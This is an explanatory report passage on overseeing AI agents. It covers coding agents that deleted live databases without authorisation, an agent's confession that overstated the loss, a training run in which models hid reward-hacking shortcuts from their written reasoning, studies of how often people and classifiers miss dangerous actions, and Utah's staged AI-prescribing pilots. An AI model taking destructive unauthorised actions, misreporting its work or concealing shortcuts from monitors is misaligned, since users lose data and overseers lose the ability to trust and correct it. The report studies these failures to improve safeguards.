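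Separating the test and live systems changes where the request goes at step 3, so a mistaken deletion destroys only test data. The agent can experiment freely, which is useful because coding agents work largely by trying things out. The separation requires a second database and some care over what goes into it, since a full copy of the live data would expose customers' details to the agent.

Backups act after step 5, so they help even when everything else has failed, provided the agent's credential cannot delete them too. In the Replit case it could not delete the history, but in the PocketOS case it could delete the backups, which were inside the volume. The age of the newest surviving copy determines how much is lost. PocketOS was missing three months of bookings until Railway recovered the rest of its data. A nightly backup in a separate account would have limited the loss to a day.

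Delayed deletion changes step 5 itself. The system hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, during which the owner can restore it. Railway's website already had a 48-hour delay for people who clicked a delete button, but deletion requests from software took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to those requests (*Undoable volume deletes*, 1 May 2026). Under the new rule, Crane, who noticed the deletion within minutes, could have cancelled it himself.

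With a 48-hour delay, a volume that an agent deletes at 5 p.m. on a Friday is permanently gone at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Replit waits seven days before permanently deleting a live database that a user has removed, which covers a weekend. These delays apply to deleting a whole volume or database, not to deleting records inside it. Lemkin's agent ran commands on records within a database, so a delay on deleting the whole volume would not have helped him. Replit's documentation refers users who have lost rows or tables to a separate recovery process.

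These controls can fail too. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files against a user's instructions, and a member of Cursor's team then acknowledged a "critical bug" in how Cursor enforced its planning mode. Engineers can reproduce and fix a software defect like this, but they cannot word a prompt so that a model always follows it.

### What six cyber-security agencies advise

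Much of this appears in general form in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the directorate wrote with two American agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it in May 2026, soon after the PocketOS deletion. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, as both coding agents did.
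- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up. One example is a system that checks permissions when it starts and never again, and Replit's shared database is another.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in a way nobody intended. An agent with the goal of keeping a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one fault can spread. An agent might invent a result that other agents then accept as true.
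- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent, tool or design choice caused an action.

The PocketOS deletion falls into at least three of these categories: the agent chose an odd way to repair a login, its token had more permissions than it needed, and the host carried out the deletion immediately. The categories are therefore more useful as a checklist than for classifying incidents.

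The guidance illustrates privilege risks with a hypothetical procurement agent. A company lets the agent approve purchases and write to vendors. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its decisions. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker can now alter contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

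Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with many to act for them. Better judgement by the agent would help a little, but the company's main mistake was to let one agent both change a contract and make payments under it. With separate credentials for the two jobs and a fresh check at each payment, an attacker who controlled the minor tool would have gained far less power. The PocketOS incident involved no attacker, but the mechanism was similar because a token created for a minor purpose also allowed drastic actions.

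Overall, the agencies advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The two coding cases suggest that this often takes little effort. Railway's remedy was to keep deleted volumes for two more days, and using an unrestricted token had saved PocketOS perhaps a few minutes of setting up narrower ones. Other actions are harder to safeguard. A company can hold an outgoing email for ten minutes in case someone wants to cancel it, but it cannot recall the email afterwards, and a customer waiting for an answer will notice the delay. The agencies sensibly ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. However, their guidance contains no evidence on how much any measure reduces the risk, and it does not rank its many recommendations,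 although a small firm such as PocketOS would have needed a ranking.

The document's strictest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Organisations already go beyond this. According to the document's opening sentence, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies later recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would hardly be needed if everyone kept to low-risk tasks. Outside government, Abdelwahab writes that many of Railway's customers now reach it through an agent, and some let the agent do most of the work. He gives no figures, but these customers run live businesses on Railway.

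A deeper problem with the advice is that the risk of a task can be a poor measure of the risk of the agent doing it. Crane's agent had a routine job in a test environment, which most managers would have called low-risk. The danger came from a token in a file on the same machine. It would be safer to rate an agent by the worst action that the credentials within its reach allow. By that measure, PocketOS was unknowingly running a high-risk agent and could have made it low-risk by deleting the token. The guidance comes close to this approach in saying that designers should ensure agents approved for low-risk tasks cannot move on to riskier ones by themselves.

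### Why an agent's explanation is not an action log

Both agents wrote confessions, which became the centre of the press coverage. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results and had "destroyed months of work in seconds". Lemkin had been using Replit for about nine days, so unless the records themselves had taken months to collect, the agent overstated the loss. It was also wrong about the chance of recovery. SaaStr nevertheless gives panic as the cause of the deletion.

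When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model writes a new explanation based on the conversation, including the user's anger and the rules the user has just quoted. It does not look up a record of the computation that produced the earlier command. The explanation may well be correct, and Crane's agent gave a plausible one when it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. But a model can write an equally fluent explanation when the true cause was something else, and the reader cannot tell the difference from the wording.

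The best evidence in the PocketOS case is the command itself. Crane and Abdelwahab had strong reasons to disagree, but both reproduce the same request to delete the same volume. That request establishes what happened, even without the confession.

Reasoning that a model writes down before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, since the reasoning may have influenced the action. It can still leave things out, and training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are tricks that earn a good score without properly doing the task. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

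*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reporting that words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The model had therefore not become more honest in its work. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, of which 11 went unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, of which about 46 went unmentioned, roughly four times as many. In a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which points to the penalty as the cause.

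This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the percentages do not carry over to coding agents in use. Even at the end of the run, the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it is worth reading. But training can change the share it leaves out, and a company that buys an agent usually cannot see how the developer trained it. An action log should therefore not depend on how many shortcuts the reasoning mentions.

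A log should instead record what crossed the boundary between the agent and other systems. Neon's *Replayable AI agents* makes the point that a record of prompts is not enough once an agent changes data, and recommends pairing the agent's history with saved states of the database. Neon sells such a service, but the argument is sound, because an investigator who knows what the agent deleted still needs a version to go back to. For the PocketOS deletion, a usable entry would have looked roughly like this:

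| What to record | The PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| When, and which agent | 24 April 2026; Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 |
| The task, and who set it | A routine job in the test environment, for PocketOS |
| The credential and its reach | A token meant for web domains, valid for the whole Railway account |
| The exact request and its target | Delete one volume, which held live data |
| Who authorised it | Nobody |
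| The result, from the system that carried it out | Volume deleted, ordinary backups no longer visible |
| How to undo it, and by when | No undo for software requests; offsite copies at Railway |

The line on the credential would have been useful even before the deletion, because a simple rule could have raised an alert when a job in the test environment used a token with access to live data. The line on whether the action can be undone matters most in the first hour, when people are deciding whether to restore a copy or start rebuilding by hand. Lemkin had only the agent's claim about this, and Crane had no answer for more than a day.

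No single company held all these facts. Railway's systems received a valid token and treated the request like one from any script, so no one could tell from Railway's records alone that an agent was acting outside its task. Cursor's side had the task and the conversation, but not the effect on the volume. Linking the two sets of records requires giving the agent its own identity instead of a borrowed token, and giving each request a reference number that both sides record. The six agencies recommend separate identities for agents, and unified logs where several agents work together.

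The agent must also be unable to alter the log. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee asks an agent that installs security updates to also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does so because its permissions let it write anywhere. The agencies therefore advise organisations to give agents no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. The system that collects the log can add entries on the agent's behalf without being able to change old ones.

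Logs of this kind grow quickly, and the agencies warn that long chains of reasoning and repeated context can make the useful entries hard to find. A company can reduce the problem by keeping full detail for actions that change something and much less for those that only read. It should also avoid copying whole tokens or customer records into the log, where another agent or an attacker could find them.

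## Coding agents' permission prompts: what people do when asked to approve

Replit's agent and PocketOS's agent both deleted live data without asking anyone. An obvious remedy is to make the agent ask first, which most coding agents can do. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely at launch but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network.

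A permission prompt is a request for approval that appears after the model produces a tool call and before the agent software carries it out. The agent pauses and shows the command. The user can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and tell the agent not to ask again about similar commands. After a refusal, the agent can look for another way to do the job.

A command may show little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In a test case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The agent runs exactly that tool, which also overwrites one of the project's source files. A careful user would probably approve the command, because there is no sign in it that a file will be overwritten. A prompt at PocketOS would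 have had the same weakness unless it showed that the volume held live data and backups.

A more useful prompt would show what the command does. The system in *Shall We Approve?* first runs the command in a sandbox, isolated from the user's real files, and reports the changes. Half of its reports were under about 0.9 kilobytes, short enough for a person to read. But in the experiments the reports went to an automated approver, so the results don't establish that people would read them.

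### Nearly every request gets a yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that people approve without reading, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Data on how users avoid the prompts is more informative. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

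Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracks how these habits change with experience. The researchers analysed whole Claude Code sessions, along with 998,481 individual tool calls from customers who had built their own agents on Claude. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The data fit that conclusion, but many of the interruptions had little to do with safety.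 People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

Only 0.8% of the tool calls in the customer sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, so the share would probably be higher for an agent that mostly writes to customers. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

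A vendor can count what users click across millions of sessions, which outsiders cannot do. But the counts don't show whether a user read a request or whether an approved action did harm. They cover only one company's customers, and some of the riskiest actions in the sample may have been tests. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so part of the change with experience may just be people adjusting their settings. The company also has an interest in the result, because it sells agents that are more useful when they stop less often, and the February study advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action. These are reasons to look for experiments in which researchers know which requests should be refused.

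### What people do when the request is dangerous

Anthropic itself ran the largest such experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people tire of reading them. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They had no data of their own at risk, so developers guarding a real project may well do better.

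People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones. They spent 142 seconds on the whole simulated day, or about eight seconds per decision.

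Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the share blocked rises to about 68%. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet unrelated to the day's tasks.

Yan used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. Anthropic's testers had to judge commands, often after dozens of others. These differences could explain much of the gap, although the participants and tasks also differed.

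Yan also let 35 people write standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was already working. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Overall, they blocked 97 of 245 excessive actions (40%). Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the others is a little weaker than in a fully randomised trial. Standing rules can save effort only if people are willing to write "allow" or "never".

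Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found similar habits in a survey of 203 professional developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Reviewing code lets a developer correct it before release, but a command the agent ran may already have done damage by then.

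Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. In Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the results probably understate carelessness.

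### Automation bias, and Ben Green's objection

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this idea to agents, along with an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. They argue that supervising an agent gradually wears down the skills needed to supervise it. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from activities such as essay writing, so the long-term effect on people who oversee agents is still uncertain.

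A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed a defect in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect and sometimes a visible failure. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident.

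Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, draws on such findings in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, so the requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt without making it less harmful. He says it also lets the vendor and the agency blame the overseer when something goes wrong. He proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

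The argument also applies to permission prompts. A log full of approvals may not show whether people considered each request before approving it, and some regulators now advise firms to check for rubber-stamping.

The usual reply is that oversight works when reviewers have enough time, information and authority. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists similar conditions: a clear limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint before risky steps, an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the request is "notification rather than control", as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it.

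Some evidence supports the reply. Yan's participants had clear descriptions and blocked most of the excessive actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) approved destructive commands less often. The authority to refuse is clearly not enough on its own, because most of Anthropic's testers did not refuse even though they were free to.

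Green and his critics disagree less than it first appears, since neither side defends merely requiring a person in the loop. They disagree about whether organisations will give that person the information, authority and time that oversight needs. Organisations can provide information and authority mostly through design, but they must pay for the person's time with every action.

### The cost of review, and the problem of sorting

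The staff time that review takes is

reviewer-hours per hour = actions per hour × share reviewed × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

If an agent, or a group of agents, takes 1,200 actions an hour and each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing every action requires ten people working without a break (1,200 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 10). At the eight seconds that Yan's participants took, it would still require nearly three people. If a person reviews only the riskiest 5%, or 60 actions an hour, at 30 seconds each, the work takes 30 minutes of every hour.

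That saving depends on somebody or something being able to tell which 5% of the actions are riskiest. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 actions are harmful. With perfect sorting, the reviewer sees all 12 among the 60 selected. If the firm picks 60 at random, the reviewer will see fewer than one harmful action on average.

In Claude Code's auto mode, software sorts the agent's actions. The agent can read and search files freely, and edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags.

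Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the 52 cases. Using both stages cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be about 10% to 30%.

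Automated checks do far worse when the user has not stated the limits of a task. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checks in three products on jobs such as cleaning up old files. In one job, the agent was supposed to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so. The checks approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. For 132 of the 143 such actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so even an ideal checker would have had to guess.

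Yang and colleagues then stated the limits in each request, such as who must own the files. The miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checks blocked fewer legitimate actions. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. The added statements contained the rules the researchers used to mark the answers, so statements written by a busy user would probably work less well.

The table applies these error rates to the 1,200 actions, assuming that a person reviews every action a check flags. In practice, the products usually send a blocked action back to the agent, which tries another way.

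| How the firm chooses what to review | Actions reviewed per hour | Reviewer time per hour | Harmful actions nobody reviews, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,200 | 10 hours | 0 |
| Riskiest 5%, sorted perfectly | 60 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| Random 5% | 60 | 30 minutes | about 11 |
| Claude Code, first stage only | about 112 | 56 minutes | about 1 |
| Claude Code, both stages | about 15 | 7 minutes | about 2 |
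| Codex, limits unstated | about 124 | 62 minutes | about 11 |
| Codex, limits stated | about 45 | 22 minutes | about 3 |

When the limits are not stated, Codex's check is no better than choosing the same number of actions at random. Writing the limits down saves 40 minutes of review an hour and catches about eight more harmful actions. The rates come from different tests, so comparing the rows for Claude Code and Codex does not show which product is better.

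The calculation also leaves out whether the reviewer notices the harm. If 10 of the 12 harmful actions reach a reviewer who refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests, the reviewer stops one or two. A reviewer who refuses 60%, as in Yan's experiment, stops six. Reviewers who see 15 requests an hour instead of 1,200 may be more alert, but neither experiment tested this.

One response is to have the software block dangerous actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands Anthropic showed its testers. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had stopped. These commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many of the actions in the study by Yang and colleagues looked normal and only had the wrong target, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

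Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and might have used manual approval for riskier work.

Automated review is already replacing the prompt. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that only about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

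### Approving a plan, or setting a boundary

People examine plans more closely than single commands. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it covers a whole task and arrives when the user is already thinking about what they want. But many of the rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well people spot danger.

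A plan also cannot cover what the agent decides later. At PocketOS, a plan for the routine job would have looked harmless, because the agent did not decide to delete the volume until a login had failed. Further checks during the task would help. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results concern speed and preference, not how many harmful actions people caught.

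Enforced limits on what an agent can do reduce the number of actions people must approve. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox where the operating system lets them change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The agent must ask for permission to go beyond these limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. If all 1,200 actions an hour had needed a prompt, this reduction would leave 192, which would take 96 minutes to review.

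Boundaries suit people who cannot judge commands. Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office work and runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The user chooses which folder the agent can reach and can let it read and write files there without letting it delete them. Anthropic reasons that a non-technical worker should not have to interpret shell commands. This also seems fairer, since the worker could hardly be blamed for approving a command they did not understand.

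A sandbox does not protect the files inside it, however, and it cannot contain actions meant to affect the outside world. The refund assistant has to send money, and an agent that answers customers has to send email. Human attention is most useful for these actions. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, 1,200 actions an hour would include about ten irreversible ones, and one full-time reviewer could spend six minutes on each instead of 30 seconds.

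That arrangement requires the firm to know beforehand which actions are irreversible. Payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletions are easy to list by type, but a firm could easily miss one like the gym cancellation.

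## Utah's AI prescriptions: human review that loosens in stages

A regulator can list the permitted actions instead of the dangerous ones. Utah did this in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, with an AI system that prescribes acne treatment. The system may prescribe only the drugs on a short list that the state agreed to. Physicians also review the prescriptions, but they review fewer as the pilot goes on.

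*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the state approved a system from Nolla Health, a New York company. Nolla says that no US state regulator had previously authorised AI to issue a patient's first prescription for a drug. Adults in Utah can use its app from $4.99 a month. They verify their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The app then takes 10 to 15 minutes to produce a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

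The AI can only select from preapproved treatment pathways, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the topical drugs tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples of what it may prescribe. The AI may not order any oral drug, including isotretinoin (Accutane), which can cause severe birth defects. The system must also block patients or refer them to a physician if, for example, they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. The office calls these rules "hard stops", but some depend on patients answering honestly, since a face scan cannot show pregnancy.

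Utah's earlier programme, with Doctronic, went live around December 2025 and covers only renewals. A patient photographs the label of a drug that a human clinician has already prescribed. The AI checks for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either renews the drug for up to 90 days or refers the case to a physician. Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract the parties signed in October 2025.

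| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted drugs | A few creams and gels | About 190 drugs, including blood thinners |
| Physicians approve every prescription first | First 100 patients, with two physicians | First 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs |
| Physicians review every prescription afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | At least 10% a month | 5–10% a month |

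Accounts of Nolla's later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, while the state and Nolla's announcement give weekly reviews and a monthly sample. It is also unclear whether the 500 patients include the first 100.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Oversight can also tighten again, under the kind of rule Knight Capital lacked for its router. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

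### Who answers for harm

Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. A 2024 state law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company, one product and a defined set of tasks if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. This "regulatory mitigation" lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, and the office can end it at any time.

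The relief is essentially a promise not to enforce. In Doctronic's agreement, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action for unlawful conduct, which includes unlicensed practice, over prescription renewals that follow the agreement. The promise does not cover anything else Doctronic does.

Federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises questions about whether the app is a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, and whether software may issue these prescriptions at all. The Utah office replies in general terms that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority, which does not answer her questions.

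Utah has settled more about responsibility than anyone had in the gym case. A licensed physician is the official prescriber on every prescription, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers claims involving AI or set aside its own money for them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. According to Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems its AI causes.

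However, Doctronic's agreement limits the named physician's accountability. In it, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber, and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The office nonetheless says that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". A patient could still sue that physician, but the physician would probably not lose their licence over the renewal. This is reasonable, because a physician who never saw a request could not have prevented the mistake, but it leaves patients depending mainly on the company and its insurance.

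Nobody knows how such a lawsuit would go. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello says courts have not worked out liability, mostly because no one has brought a case that requires them to.

### What 100 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians check 100 prescriptions and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record in n cases is

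(1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1%, 100 cases would come out clean about 37% of the time, so a clean record is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. At 3%, it would happen only about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3% the 95% upper bound. To find the bound for any number of cases, one sets the formula equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
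|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, and probably is for acne creams, but the first two stages cannot show that. If a drug seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no case among 500 patients.

The 95% agreement target allows five disagreements in 100 cases, each of which could be a harmless difference of opinion or a serious mistake. The target is a fair test of general competence, since an AI that physicians agreed with only 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing, but it does not measure the rate of serious errors. Nolla already reports agreement above 96%, and its chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more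 than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none of those had contained a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be about 0.03%. But Fadul did not give the number of serious errors, and the tests did not involve live prescribing.

The bounds also hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, the bounds double, to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. Two physicians in the first stage should help, but both may miss the same error if they see the same photographs and the same suggestion. Reviewers can also tire, as users of coding agents do. The state could measure how often reviewers miss errors by mixing a few deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones.

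The first patients may also differ from later ones. Nolla's AI relies on images of faces, and its accuracy could vary with skin colour, as it did in the gender classifiers that Gebru and colleagues described. If only five of the first 100 patients had dark skin and the AI made no errors with them, the upper bound on its error rate for that group would still be 45%. A fairness test is therefore still necessary, and needs far more patients than the first stage has.

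A new version of the model raises a similar problem, because the track record comes from the old version. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to use clinical outcomes in training and to update the system's guidelines regularly, so the AI could have changed by the time physicians stop approving each renewal. Rerunning the earlier cases on every new version would reveal some faults, but not mistakes on kinds of patients missing from those cases.

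In the last stage, physicians will miss most errors that nobody reports. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contain a serious error. A random 10% sample has a 59% chance of including none of them. Nolla's physicians will also review every case that involves a side effect or a referral, so they should hear about a bad rash. They are less likely to hear from a patient who is treated for acne but has another skin condition that the cream slowly makes worse.

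Utah has already tightened one of its tests. Doctronic could originally have moved to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The list has about 190 drugs, so that averages little more than one prescription per drug, and physicians might have checked no renewals for some of them. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 separately. If physicians find no serious errors in a group, the upper bound on its rate of serious errors is 1.2%, though rarer drugs within the group could still get little attention.

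### Results so far

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers about the first three months of the renewal pilot, when neither Doctronic nor the public reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely.

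These results provide little evidence about AI prescribing without a physician, because physicians were still approving every renewal. They do show that Doctronic did not move to a new stage simply because time had passed. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had postponed most measurements of them until it knew more about safety.

Doctronic's own study is more favourable. It found that the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care differs from renewing a drug that a patient already takes.

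### Access to care, and physicians' objections

Supporters argue that without AI prescriptions, many patients face a long wait or no treatment. Doctronic's proposal states that 24 of Utah's 29 counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped AI could lower costs and increase access in low-risk care. Fadul adds that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases have more time for melanoma.

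The shortage is real, but it does not show how much the AI adds. Doctronic already offered video appointments with more than 100 physicians in Utah for $39, so people who are comfortable online mainly gain a lower price and faster service. The argument is also stronger for renewals than for acne. Running out of blood-pressure tablets is more dangerous than waiting a month for an acne cream, but a wrong decision about the tablets is also more dangerous than one about the cream.

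Physicians have objected both to letting AI prescribe and to how it is supervised. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania as saying that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. Utah responds that it does not license any AI company to practise medicine. That is legally correct, but once physicians review prescriptions only afterwards, the software makes the decision that a licensed person used to make.

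The American Medical Association's John Whyte warned of serious risks if AI works "without physician input", and the Utah Medical Association worried that AI would miss nuances, according to Techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals*. Utah's own medical board has raised concerns about how the state supervises the prescribing pilots. The board's AI working group now comments on proposals before the state approves them.

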